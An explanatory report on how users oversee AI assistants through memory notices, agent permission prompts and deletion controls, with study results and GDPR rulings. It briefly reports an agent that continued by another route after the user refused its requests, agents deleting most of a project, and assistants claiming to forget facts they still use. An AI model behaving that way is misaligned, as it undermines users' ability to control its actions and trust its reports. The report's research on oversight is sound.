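People turned back at most of the warnings in the first three rows. The two SSL warnings were about the same kind of problem, so the difference between them suggests that design matters a great deal, but the users of the two browsers may also have differed. In *Your Reputation Precedes You*, Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues found that people's browsing history affected whether they heeded Chrome's malware warnings.

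WeLiveSecurity's *Warning fatigue means browser users ignore up to 70% of security alerts* (2013) quotes two possible explanations from the researchers for the 70.2% rate. Either people were ignoring valid warnings, or Chrome was showing them too many invalid ones. If many warnings were invalid, many of the people who clicked through were right to do so, not careless, but the false alarms may have taught them to ignore real ones. According to CRN's *Google Chrome Users May Suffer From Attack Warning Fatigue*, Akhawe and Felt advised designers to limit how many warnings people see.

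Browser warnings have several advantages over a notice about an assistant's memory. Most people rarely see them, so they are less likely to get used to them. The warnings describe a danger people want to avoid, such as a stolen password, and appear before the harm happens. They are also hard to miss. Bitdefender's *Users more aware of browser security warnings, study finds* notes that full-page warnings had replaced the toolbars browsers once used for phishing alerts. To stay safe, a person only has to leave the page.

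That simplicity means a browser warning, such as one about phishing, can protect people who obey it without understanding it. Google Research's *Adrienne Porter Felt*, a list of her publications, describes a later survey of more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users. According to the page, better designs had persuaded more people to heed warnings, but earlier work suggested that many still did not understand them. The woman with the note about epilepsy, however, has to understand what the assistant saved and decide whether she wants it used, because no single response is safe for every note.

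### What this means for a "Memory updated" notice

No published study appears to have measured how many people read ChatGPT's "Memory updated" notices or act on them, but research on banners and warnings suggests where those notices are likely to fail.

"User has epilepsy" takes about a second to read, but the woman first has to open the list to see it. If she behaves like the participants in Nouwens and colleagues' experiment, she probably won't. If she did, she would have to decide whether the note was true and whether she wanted the assistant to keep it, which takes longer than reading it. She would also have little reason to expect a problem, since only about 9% of the notes that Dash and colleagues studied had weak support or none. Showing the text of the note in the notice, with a delete button beside it, would remove the need to open the list.

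The default is probably a bigger obstacle. ChatGPT saves the note before the notice appears, so the note stays unless the user deletes it. Most visitors in the cookie experiments kept the setting they started with, and there is little reason to expect people in the middle of a chat to make more effort. ChatGPT could instead ask before saving anything, but in Dash and colleagues' study, accounts with any saved notes had about 32 on average, and users might soon start dismissing that many questions. If ChatGPT asked only about health, religion and the other specially protected categories, which made up roughly 7% of the notes, the average would fall to about two questions per account. Claude doesn't store health topics by default, which avoids some of those questions.

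Users may take longer to stop noticing the notice than they do with cookie banners. The accounts in that study each had at least 100 conversations, so even if every note came with a notice, people would have seen fewer than one for every three conversations on average. But ChatGPT also displays short status messages when it searches the web or runs code, and users may learn to ignore anything that looks similar. Giving every memory notice a brighter design would help for a while. Reserving a distinct design for sensitive notes would probably work better, because users would rarely see it and would usually have a reason to pay attention when they did.

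The timing of the notice could make it even less effective. Security Magazine describes an experiment by Jenkins, Vance and colleagues in which 74% of people ignored a security message that appeared as they were closing a web page. The figure was 79% for people watching a video and 87% for those copying a confirmation code. People paid much more attention when the message appeared while they were not busy. A memory notice shown during a chat appears when the user wants to read the answer, so she might pay more attention to it once she has finished.

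OpenAI could test these explanations by randomly varying the notices and recording how often users open or delete a note. If people ignored even their first notice, habituation to the notice itself could not be the reason, although habituation to similar messages could be. If showing the note's text in the notice led many more people to delete notes, the extra click would be an important part of the effort that had deterred them. OpenAI would also need to check whether people had deleted the right notes, because a higher deletion rate could simply mean that they were deleting everything to get rid of the notices.

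Even a well-designed notice works best when it shows a single new note. When ChatGPT rewrites its profile of a user, it may change several details at once. If it notified users of every revision, they would have more notices to read and would probably get used to them sooner. Without those notices, they would have to check the profile regularly and work out what had changed.

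## Permission prompts, from phone apps to AI agents

Researchers know little about how people respond to memory notices, but they have measured how people respond when an AI system asks permission before it acts. AI agents often pause during a task and ask the user to allow or refuse one specific action. Software can record every answer to these permission prompts, and researchers can plant an action that the user ought to refuse. They can then calculate a catch rate, the share of bad actions that the user stops. This makes permission prompts the best-measured case of ordinary users supervising an AI system.

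An action is usually easier to judge than an inference. A request to delete a file names the file, and the effect is immediate. Someone who reads the note "user is anxious about her health" has to work out where it came from and which future answers it might affect. But checking a stored note can take less expertise than checking an action. Many of an agent's commands make sense only to programmers, while the woman in the earlier example needs no training to know whether she has epilepsy.

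### Phone apps

When a person installed an app on an early Android phone, the phone listed everything the app could access, such as contacts or location. The person had to accept the whole list or do without the app. In 2012, Felt, Ha and colleagues studied how people used these lists. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, write that the study found people paid limited attention to the lists and had limited understanding of them. The timing probably didn't help, because someone installing a game wants to play it and can't know when or why it will look up their location.

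In 2015, Android began asking for permission when an app first needed access. A person who taps a camera button and then sees a request to use the camera can easily tell what the request is for. This fits other Android research that Salerno and colleagues cite, in which people's willingness to grant access depended on the context. But an app usually keeps a permission once it has it. Someone who lets a map use their location to find a restaurant may also have let it use their location next month, in a situation they were not thinking about. Their answer becomes a standing rule, a decision made in advance about a whole class of actions. AI agents use both one-time answers and standing rules, and people have trouble with each.

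### What programmers approve

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can run commands on a user's computer. Until August 2026, it asked by default before running most commands or changing files. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 97% of the commands are safe and useful, a perfectly attentive user would approve 97% of them. Anthropic points out that users of the same product reject 39% of plans, the outlines that Claude sometimes presents before starting work. But users often reject a plan just to ask for a better one, and a plan can be disappointing without being dangerous. The higher rejection rate suggests that people read plans, but it is weaker evidence about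 whether they read commands.

Many users have arranged to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking. Between a quarter and a half of active users, depending on how one reads Anthropic's percentages, have a rule broad enough to allow almost any action. A rule that allows anything run through Python is one example, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. A quarter of interactive sessions start with all prompts switched off.

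To measure attention directly, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed. Just 143 testers (13.6%) refused, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. An automatic reviewer, a language model that checks each action before it runs, blocked 89% of the same commands.

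Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Habituation during the session is a likely cause of the decline, but it can't fully explain the low catch rate, because about five in six testers approved the command even when it came early. They may have developed the habit of approving prompts while using other tools, or they may never have thought that reading commands was part of the job. Anthropic doesn't report whether the timing of the command was random. If it wasn't, the testers who had seen 50 prompts may have included more people who click quickly.

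The test setting probably made people less careful than they would be at work. The testers were using an environment built for the study, with none of their own files at risk, so they had little reason to be careful. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82% of practitioners said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment.

Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It published the experiment in the announcement that made its automatic reviewer the default for most individual and team subscribers, and it wants customers to leave the agent running for hours. The company describes the planted commands only as clearly dangerous, so outsiders can't judge how obvious they were or whether they happened to be the kind the automatic reviewer catches easily. A catch rate of 13.6% is still poor, but it comes from one kind of test, and the rate for a programmer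 guarding a company's live database could be considerably higher.

Anthropic's data from real use offer some support. The company had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to such analysis. The model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic reviewer. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work, but people were approving seriously harmful actions outside the laboratory too.

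### Why people approve

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners about these decisions and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. In the survey, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. These answers are hard to reconcile with a catch rate of 13.6%. The survey may have attracted unusually careful people, and people also tend to overestimate how careful they are.

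The practitioners' reasons for approving were mostly practical. One said that reading every prompt defeated the purpose of a faster tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another often approved without much thought when rushing to deliver something. Someone else had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests. A third of the survey respondents said they had become less careful over time, but 77% said they check more carefully when a request involves writing, deleting or gaining extra privileges, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. Checking selectively makes sense, but it works only if the danger is visible at a glance.

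Users often can't easily judge what a permission prompt is asking them to approve. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents deleting, damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. In one example, a user asked OpenAI's Codex agent to replace a word in a file. The prompt displayed a dense line of code that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and then searched for both the old word and the new one. The user could also tell Codex to stop asking about the command that made the replacement, which would presumably cover edits to other files. Short commands can be just as hard to judge. "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains.

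Weak user review was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 cases the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt did not make the effect clear (some reports involved both). People tend to post when something goes wrong, so these counts don't measure how often prompts fail. In some cases, reading the prompt more closely would not have been enough, because it did not make clear what the command would do.

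Refusing a request may not stop an agent from doing the same thing another way, either. After one practitioner in the interviews turned down several requests from Codex, it stopped asking and continued by another method, and the practitioner could not tell whether that method respected the refusals. Zhong and colleagues explain that an agent barred from opening a file with its built-in reading tool can sometimes print the same file with an ordinary system command, which the restriction does not cover. Salerno and colleagues suggest that users need a way to rule out a whole approach as well as a single action.

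Software designers can mistake repeated approval for a preference. Some systems learn from a user's past answers to permission prompts and begin to answer for them. If the user clicked "allow" 40 times in one afternoon because of a deadline, a system that learned from those clicks would keep approving such requests indefinitely.

### Ordinary users and their own rules

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested whether people would do better by setting rules in advance. Unlike Anthropic's testers and Salerno's interviewees, none of the 113 US adults in the analysis worked in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions, 11 of which were necessary for its assigned tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven went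 beyond those tasks, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

One group approved or refused every action. For the second group, a language model allowed eight routine actions and sent the user the other ten, including all seven that went too far. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

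| | Approved each action | Automatic review first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Actions beyond the task that were blocked | about 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Approval rate when asked about such an action | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Average time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least. After adjusting for the mix of actions and their order, Yan estimates that they blocked 20 percentage points less than people who approved each action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). They also blocked about 15 points less than the automatic-review group, but that gap was no longer statistically reliable after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. Most necessary actions went ahead in all three groups.

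The rules failed mainly because most of them left the decision for later. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. When the assistant asked, they usually said yes. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

"Ask" is a reasonable rule for spending money, since a person may welcome one purchase but not the next. It is harder to explain why 23 of 35 people chose "ask" for private information. Both actions in that category went beyond the task, so "never" would have blocked them without hindering the task. Participants could not have known this when they set the rule, but some had already stated a firm view. Before the task, Yan had asked them whether an assistant should do certain things, such as reading private messages without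 being asked to. In 56 cases, a participant answered "never", then set the rule to "ask" and received a prompt about that action. They approved it in 24 of those cases.

It is unclear why people approved more after setting rules. They don't seem to have clicked hastily, since they spent about nine seconds on each prompt, compared with about eight in the group that approved everything. Nor can the only reason be that the most cautious people had chosen "never" and so received fewer prompts, because their automatic blocks would then have made up for the missing refusals, and the group's total of blocks and refusals would not have fallen. Perhaps setting rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan's experiment can't test this because the groups differed in several ways at once.

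Participants in all three groups gave similarly high ratings for how in control they felt. A company choosing between these designs by user satisfaction alone could not have told that one of them let noticeably more through.

Yan randomly assigned the first participants to groups, but too few ended up writing rules, so Yan put all later recruits, who may have differed from the earlier ones, in that group. The result held when Yan reanalyzed only the original random sample, with a gap of 25 points between the rules group and the approve-each-action group. That estimate is rough (10 to 40 points) because the sample had only 16 people in the rules group.

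### Rules that decide too much

Claude Code's users made the opposite mistake from Yan's participants. The Claude Code users' rules decided so many requests automatically that they were asked about almost none. Experience with prompts may explain the difference. Yan's participants wrote their rules before seeing any prompts and then received about 11, while programmers who add a rule to Claude Code have often clicked through hundreds. After six months with the assistant, Yan's participants might have changed many of their "ask" rules to "allow".

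A broad rule can also outlast the task it was made for. In one report that Zhong and colleagues collected, a user of the programming agent Cursor switched off protection against deletion so that the agent could delete duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

Narrower rules might avoid both problems. Yan suggests that software could notice patterns in what the user approves and propose rules based on them. If the user always approves messages to one person, for example, the software could propose allowing those while still asking about new recipients. Conleash, a system Yan cites, reuses an approval only for the same tool within set limits. The user would still have to judge each proposed rule, but this takes less foresight than deciding in advance about all spending or all messages.

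A standing rule also works only if software recognizes which actions it covers. Yan built a tool that used a language model to sort other programs' functions into categories based on their descriptions. In a simulation of "never" rules, the tool failed to stop 14% of the functions it should have blocked and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. The experiment with people avoided these errors because Yan had sorted the 18 actions by hand. In a real product, some refused actions would still go through, even for a user who had chosen "never" every time.

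### Why the catch rates are so far apart

People who approved each action in Yan's study blocked about 60% of the excessive ones. Anthropic's testers, most of whom presumably knew far more about computers, blocked 13.6% of the dangerous ones. Several differences between the studies could explain this gap, and no experiment has tested them separately.

The most obvious difference is the number of prompts. Yan's participants answered at most 18, while some of Anthropic's testers had answered more than 50 before the dangerous one appeared. But the testers' catch rate was only 17% even early on, so session length can explain only a small part of the gap. How often something was wrong may matter more. In Yan's study, seven of 18 actions went too far, so anyone paying attention would soon have learned to expect trouble. Anthropic's testers saw one planted command in an entire session.

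The wording was also very different. Yan's assistant described its actions in plain language, such as "Read your private messages", and kept technical names behind an information icon, whereas the testers saw commands. A dangerous command can be obvious to a programmer who reads it but looks much like a safe one to someone skimming.

Yan also told participants that their job was to make decisions "like supervising a new assistant", and asked them to answer carefully. Supervision was their whole task, whereas Anthropic's testers also had coding to do and knew that someone was evaluating them but not on what. The testers' situation was closer to real use, where people approve an agent's actions while using it to get something done.

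Finally, the two studies counted different things as a failure. The planted commands were dangerous, so approving one was clearly a mistake. Yan counted the approval of any action that the task did not require. One of the seven such actions was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which 30 of the 34 people approving each action allowed. Most of them probably thought it was a good idea. The group blocked 68% of the other six actions. Some approvals of those six may have been deliberate too, since a person can decide that travel insurance is worth $12.

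Neither figure is a general measure of how well users supervise AI. The 60% comes from fresh participants who read plain descriptions, saw frequent problems and had nothing else to do, while the 13.6% comes from people who were busy with other work and had little reason to expect a problem. Giving Anthropic's testers a plain description of each command's effect would show how much the wording matters. Telling half of them to watch for dangerous commands would show how much the instructions matter.

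### Asking before an assistant remembers

An assistant could use the same kind of prompt before it saves a note. For *MemoSync*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 developers who use programming agents, and all 12 wanted the agent to ask before writing to its memory. But none maintained their agent's memory over time, and ten usually checked it only after something had gone wrong. One of them opened the memory during the interview and found more than a thousand lines.

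Zhang and colleagues built MemoSync, which prompts the developer to review notes before the agent starts on a request. It proposes new notes, suggests notes from other projects that might help, and points out entries that conflict or look out of date. The developer accepts, edits or rejects each one, then confirms which notes the agent will use for that request. In the paper's example, a developer who wants to add a payment method to an online shop makes seven decisions about stored notes before confirming the final list.

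In a trial with 132 people, those using MemoSync did better on programming tasks than people whose agent saved notes automatically or who kept notes in a text file. On average, their idea of what the agent remembered also matched its memory most closely. They did more checking and correcting, but did not report a heavier workload. This is the best evidence so far that people will do the work of confirming an AI system's notes. However, the trial lasted about two hours, and the second project reused some of what participants had learned in the first, so good notes helped them finish in a way that they wouldn't immediately help someone chatting about dinner. The trial also tested the whole system, which shows developers which notes the agent is using as it works and checks afterward whether it followed them, so the confirmations may explain only part of the improvement. Nine developers then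 used MemoSync on their own projects, but only for a week, which is too short to tell whether they would eventually start clicking "accept" without reading.

Other users are less keen. Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026), in *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, interviewed 12 disabled adults about what they tell AI assistants. Eight discussed a control on each message to choose whether the assistant remembers it, and four of them rejected the idea. One said that nobody can predict when a fact will be relevant. Another doubted they would use the control, because they didn't notice when the assistant saved things anyway. But all five people who discussed a visible record of what the assistant stores liked the idea.

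For some of these users, repeated questions would undo much of memory's benefit. Seven of the 12 welcomed memory because it spared them from repeatedly explaining their disability, and two of the seven type slowly. These counts are only a rough guide because the sample is small and the researchers suggested the controls themselves. They also asked about a control the user operates, which is not quite the same as a question from the assistant. But the objection about relevance applies to both. When the woman in the example mentions her hospital appointment, she can't foresee a message to a new manager two months later.

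Standing rules would spare people most permission prompts. Xu and colleagues surveyed 146 people about things they had told an assistant and later wanted it to forget, and sorted the answers into 15 categories, including health, romantic relationships and emotionally vulnerable moments. They built FENCE, which keeps any conversation in a chosen category out of the assistant's memory. All 15 categories are on by default. Unlike Yan's rules, FENCE's have no "ask" setting, so they apply automatically unless the user steps in.

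The 15 people who tried FENCE rated it as more usable and more trustworthy than ordinary memory controls, and 12 of them found it easier to understand what the assistant would remember. FENCE did not significantly reduce their mental effort. Xu and colleagues were testing their own system, and the study measured opinions during a short trial, so it can't show whether the rules would keep the right things out of memory over months of use.

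FENCE also has to recognize what it should exclude. On 1,300 test messages, the small language model it relies on found 82% of the category labels that at least two of three human judges had assigned. About a third of the labels it assigned were ones the judges had rejected. A larger commercial model found 94% but assigned about as many labels the judges had rejected. These mistakes matter because FENCE excludes the whole conversation and, unless the user changes the setting, deletes it after 24 hours. The woman's request for help moving a meeting would disappear along with the remark about epilepsy. Some participants objected to this, and one suggested removing only the sensitive details.

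If an AI system asked before using a note, as phones ask before an app first uses the camera, the user would have more information to decide with. She would know who would read the message and could see what the note added to it. In *Before Bringing It Up*, Guo, He and Quan (2026) interviewed eight users of AI companions about memory. One wanted to be asked before each use. Others cared more about being able to edit or delete what the companion had stored, though nobody argued against being asked.

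Guo and colleagues point out that asking permission can itself be an unwelcome reminder. Someone enjoying an evening out may not want an AI companion to ask whether it may bring up their divorce. They propose asking without revealing the content. This would spare people's feelings but create another uninformative prompt, since users can't judge whether a note should be used without knowing which note it is.

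The number of questions is also a problem. An assistant saves a note once but may use it in hundreds of answers. If it asked every time, users would probably approve nearly everything or switch the questions off, as Claude Code's users do. It could instead ask only when a sensitive note was about to appear in something meant for another person. A question like "Mention your epilepsy in this message to your manager?" would be rare, plainly worded and about a specific action, so it should work better than a request to approve a technical command in the middle of a coding session. Plain wording doesn't always prevent unnecessary access, though. In Yan's study, 12 of the 34 people who were asked to approve each action let the assistant read their private messages when no task required it.

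## Correcting or deleting an entry and checking that it worked

A permission prompt lets people stop a mistake before it happens. If they miss it, or the assistant never asks, they have to correct the record afterward. Suppose the woman in the example finds the note "User has epilepsy" among her saved ChatGPT memories. The note is false, because the hospital appointment was for her mother. She can delete it in seconds, but the mistake may remain in several other places, and she has to deal with each one separately.

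### Where the mistake may survive

The table follows the mistake through ChatGPT, using OpenAI's help page on memory and OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*.

| Where it may be | What she has to do | What happens then |
|---|---|---|
| Saved memory | Delete it in the settings or ask ChatGPT to forget it | ChatGPT stops using the note, but OpenAI may keep a log of it for up to 30 days |
| Memory summary | Correct or delete the item | The chats and files behind it stay |
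| The original chat and any later chat that repeats the mistake | Delete each one, including archived chats | The chat leaves her account at once, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days |
| A file in her Library | Delete the file itself | Deleting only the chat would have left the file in place |
| A connected app, such as Gmail | Disconnect the app | ChatGPT can't look there again, but old chats that used the app's content stay |
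| Data for training new models | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone" | OpenAI stops using her new chats for training |

OpenAI may keep a chat past the 30-day limit for security or legal reasons, or if it has already removed the details that linked the chat to her account. She has no obvious way to find out whether either exception applies.

If she deletes only the note, ChatGPT can still draw on the old chat and might write the note again. OpenAI warns that when people turn memory off and later back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from the chats still in their history. To be safe, she has to delete the chat as well. OpenAI can't restore deleted chats, so she permanently loses everything else in it.

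She could correct the note instead by telling ChatGPT that the appointment was her mother's. That would fix the mistake about her, but ChatGPT might then save a health fact about her mother, who can't see or delete it. The correction would also create another chat that mentions epilepsy.

In Claude, she would have to delete both the note and the chat. Anthropic removes a deleted chat from the user's history immediately and from its own systems within 30 days, according to its *Delete or rename a conversation*. The switch for turning memory off is a poor way to fix one note. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Memory Now Follows You Into Cowork*, it lets the user either pause memory, which keeps every entry but stops Claude from using them, or reset it, which permanently deletes them all.

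Google tells Gemini users who want to remove something Gemini learned from a connected app that they must delete every chat containing the information and disconnect the app. Otherwise, Gemini could find it again in whichever source was left. Deleting a chat also deletes any documents the user created in it, according to Google's *Find & manage your recent chats in Gemini Apps*. However, in a May 2024 version of its help pages, Google said that it kept chats seen by human reviewers for up to three years, separately from the user's account, even if the user deleted their activity.

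### Copies in other words

A user who deletes every message that mentions epilepsy may still leave the information behind. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) gives examples from three assistants, all from August 2026. ChatGPT brought up a fact right after the user asked it to forget that fact. Copilot said it would not retain a fact, and the user removed the fact from the saved memories, but Copilot mentioned it again because it was still in the chat history. In Gemini, the user deleted the individual messages that mentioned Paris, but the remaining replies still revealed where the user lived. These are single demonstrations, so they show that such failures happen but not how often.

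The Gemini example has a general cause. A model writes each reply after reading some earlier messages, known as its context, so a reply can carry information from any of them. Ohrimenko therefore argues that deleting a message m should also delete every reply that the model wrote with m in its context, every reply it wrote with one of those replies in its context, and so on:

Dep(m) = {m} ∪ Dep(m′), for every reply m′ that had m in its context

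For example, suppose the woman mentions the hospital appointment in message 1, and the assistant acknowledges it in message 2. She asks how to get to a conference in message 3, and in message 4 the assistant recommends the train because she shouldn't drive. Weeks later, she asks about a site visit in message 5. The assistant rereads message 4, but not message 1, and suggests in message 6 that a colleague drive her. A search for "epilepsy" might find only messages 1 and 2, but Ohrimenko's rule also removes messages 4 and 6.

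The rule can delete too much, since a reply may have had the fact in its context without using it. Ohrimenko built DeLLM, a system that limits this problem by giving the model only the most relevant earlier messages and recording which ones it used for each reply. On one of two test sets, a small OpenAI model recovered 64% of the wording of the correct answers with DeLLM, compared with 67% with ordinary memory. On the other, it recovered 34% with DeLLM and 12% with ordinary memory. DeLLM can still miss links between the user's own messages, so deleting "I live in Paris" may leave "I usually run next to river Seine" in place.

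*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of work on AI agents with lasting memory, found that researchers studying deletion had worked mostly on removing training data from models, and much less on removing everything that an agent derived from a deleted memory.

### False, outdated, disputable and unwanted entries

The woman can judge from her own knowledge which facts are false or outdated, and documents such as medical records could confirm many of her judgments. Software can update an entry about a planned trip once the date has passed, but it can't tell from the date alone that someone has moved or divorced. She may prefer to update an outdated entry, such as "User lives in Leeds", rather than delete it, since it might still be useful to know that she used to live there.

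Suppose ChatGPT has concluded, from several chats a user had with it before a job interview, that she "fears failure". She knows whether she was nervous that week, but most people fear failure sometimes, and there is no agreed point at which that fear becomes a character trait. People can also be wrong about themselves, so her denial doesn't prove the entry false. ChatGPT is no better placed to judge, because it may have heard from her mainly when she was worried and it has no test for the trait either.

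She can still judge the evidence, if the assistant shows it to her. Three chats before one interview are weak evidence about her personality. She could replace the entry with something she can check, such as "was nervous about a job interview in March". She can also judge the entry's effects. If ChatGPT starts steering her toward less ambitious jobs, she can object without first proving that she is brave.

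When an entry is true but she doesn't want it, the question is instead what the assistant may do with it. If she really had epilepsy, she would have nothing to correct, but she might want the assistant to use the fact when she asked about medication and not in messages to her employer. Xu and colleagues make a similar point about someone who generally wants health information kept out of memory but would like the assistant to remember an allergy.

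### What people believe deletion does

For *Hoovered Up as a Data Point* (2025), Malki and colleagues surveyed 211 people in the United Kingdom, all but one of whom had used ChatGPT. They showed participants a fictional assistant's settings and asked when certain things would happen after they deleted all their chats.

| Expected result | Immediately | Later | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| I can no longer see my chats | 90.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
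| My chats are permanently deleted | 76.4% | 18.4% | 5.2% |
| The model loses the patterns it learned from my data | 31.8% | 20.8% | 47.4% |

Most participants expected deletion to take less than the 30 days that OpenAI and Anthropic allow themselves. More than half also expected that deleting their chats would remove what the model had learned from them. It doesn't, because training changes the numbers that make up the model, and deleting the text doesn't change them back. When asked about opting out of training, 54% correctly said that it affects only future training, 36% thought that it also removes what the model has already learned, and 10% thought that it does nothing.

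The fictional assistant had no privacy policy, so these answers can only be judged against real companies' practices. The researchers also didn't ask participants whether deleting a chat removes a memory saved from it. Assuming that it does is the mistake the woman in the example is most likely to make. But deletion matters to many users. About 31% of participants had deleted their chat history, the most common of the eight privacy measures in the survey.

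Earlier research on other kinds of software found a similar misunderstanding. *ExD*, a 2023 paper on explaining deletion, describes a study by Murillo and colleagues in which people believed data was gone once they could no longer see it. *ExD* also notes that some participants expected companies to keep deleted data for business rather than technical reasons.

Other users trust deletion too little. In the trial by Xu and colleagues, one participant deleted both the memories and the conversation to "cover my bases", and still wasn't sure the assistant had lost the information. In the same researchers' survey, some people had repeatedly deleted things but weren't sure they were gone, while others had done nothing because they didn't know what would work. Both reactions are understandable when similar buttons do different things and none shows what information is left.

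### What the law lets a user demand

In the European Union, the GDPR gives users rights beyond a product's own controls. A user can request a copy of her data, and the company normally has to answer within a month. She can have inaccurate data corrected, and she can require the company to limit its use of a disputed fact while it checks whether the fact is accurate. She can also have data erased in certain cases, such as when the company no longer needs it or when she withdraws the consent the company relied on. The company may refuse if, for example, another law requires it to keep the data.

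The right to correction works well for false and outdated facts. It doesn't suit facts that are true but unwanted, so a user would have to rely on erasure or object to how the company uses them. It is less clear how the right applies to judgments such as "fears failure", and the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, has taken different approaches to them.

In *YS and Others* (2014), people who had applied for Dutch residence permits wanted to see the legal analysis in their files. The court held that the facts about them were personal data but the analysis was not, partly because applicants couldn't check it for accuracy as they could a fact. By that reasoning, a company might have to disclose what a user said about her interview but not what its system concluded from it.

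The court took a broader view in *Nowak* (2017). Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, had failed an exam and wanted to see his script. The court held that his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data, because personal data can include opinions and assessments about someone. On this reading, a user should be able to get a copy of the entry "fears failure".

The right to correction may not cover an inferred entry such as "fears failure". In *Nowak*, the court said that Nowak could not use this right to fix his wrong exam answers. Accuracy depends on the purpose of the data, and his script accurately recorded what he had known on the day. An AI company could similarly argue that "fears failure" accurately records what its model inferred. The user could reply that the assistant uses the entry as a fact about her, not as a record of what the model inferred. Her argument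 seems stronger the more the entry shapes the advice she gets, but *Nowak* doesn't settle the question.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated check rated her credit as too poor. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in terms she could understand, of how the system had used her data to reach that result. A complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the outcome might help. If the company claimed the details were trade secrets, it would have to show them to a court or regulator, which would decide what she could see.

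Such an explanation would be very useful to someone with a puzzling entry in an assistant's memory. But the ruling concerned the GDPR's rules on fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing someone a contract. A clumsy draft email is unlikely to count as such a decision, especially since the user decides whether to send it.

In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued that European law gives people little control over what companies infer about them, and that companies should have to justify high-risk inferences before using them. They counted an inference as high-risk if it was hard to verify and either invaded someone's privacy or could damage their reputation. A company would have to explain why the data was an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference was relevant to the company's purpose,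 and whether the data and methods were reliable. People could then challenge an inference as unreasonable.

This proposal would suit the inference "fears failure" better than a right to correction would, because the user wouldn't have to prove what she is like. She could argue that three chats are too little evidence, or that an assistant that helps with emails doesn't need to infer her personality. However, the proposal is not law, and people would still disagree about what is reasonable. An inference can also be reasonable but wrong, as "User has epilepsy" arguably was.

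The GDPR's general principles apply to assistant memory, but Xu and colleagues point out that these principles don't specify how an assistant should turn a conversation into lasting memory. Privacy International's *Large language models and data protection* goes further and argues that people can't properly exercise their data rights over language models at all. In March 2025, for example, the privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority after ChatGPT falsely told a Norwegian man that he had murdered two of his children. ChatGPT later began searching the web for information about people and stopped repeating the story, but noyb argued that the false information might still be inside the model. The complaint was about what the model had learned in training, not a user's saved memories, but a user who has deleted a memory also can't conclude that the information is gone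 just because the assistant no longer mentions it.

### Checking that the entry is gone

The simplest way to check a deletion is to ask the assistant for the deleted information. One participant in the study by Xu and colleagues asked the assistant to forget a phone number and, after it confirmed, asked for the number. The assistant replied that it did not remember it, but the number was still visible earlier in the same chat, and the participant said, "I don't believe it."

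The participant was right to be skeptical. An assistant might say it doesn't have a piece of information because the company deleted it, because the software failed to retrieve it this time, or because the user told it not to mention the subject. The model also can't see the company's logs or backups, so it can't confirm that the information is gone. A correct answer is much better evidence that the information was kept. If the assistant names a rare illness that the user hasn't mentioned in the current chat, that fact is almost certainly still stored somewhere.

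Repeating the question helps, but less than one might expect. If a surviving fact comes up in a share p of answers, and the answers are independent, the chance of getting n denials in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a fact that survived deletion came up in half of the answers, three questions in a row would miss it 12.5% of the time. If it came up in only one answer in five, three questions would miss it 51% of the time, and the user would need 14 denials to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. These figures assume that the answers are independent, which real answers aren't. An assistant that avoids talking about health might refuse all 14 questions even if the fact was still stored.

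A user testing whether a deletion worked should wait at least 30 days, because the information may still be awaiting deletion before then. She should start a new chat, since the old one may contain the fact. "What do you know about my health?" is a safer question than "Do you remember that I have epilepsy?", which gives the assistant the answer and might create a new memory. In ChatGPT, she can ask in a temporary chat that uses her existing memories, because temporary chats don't create or change memories.

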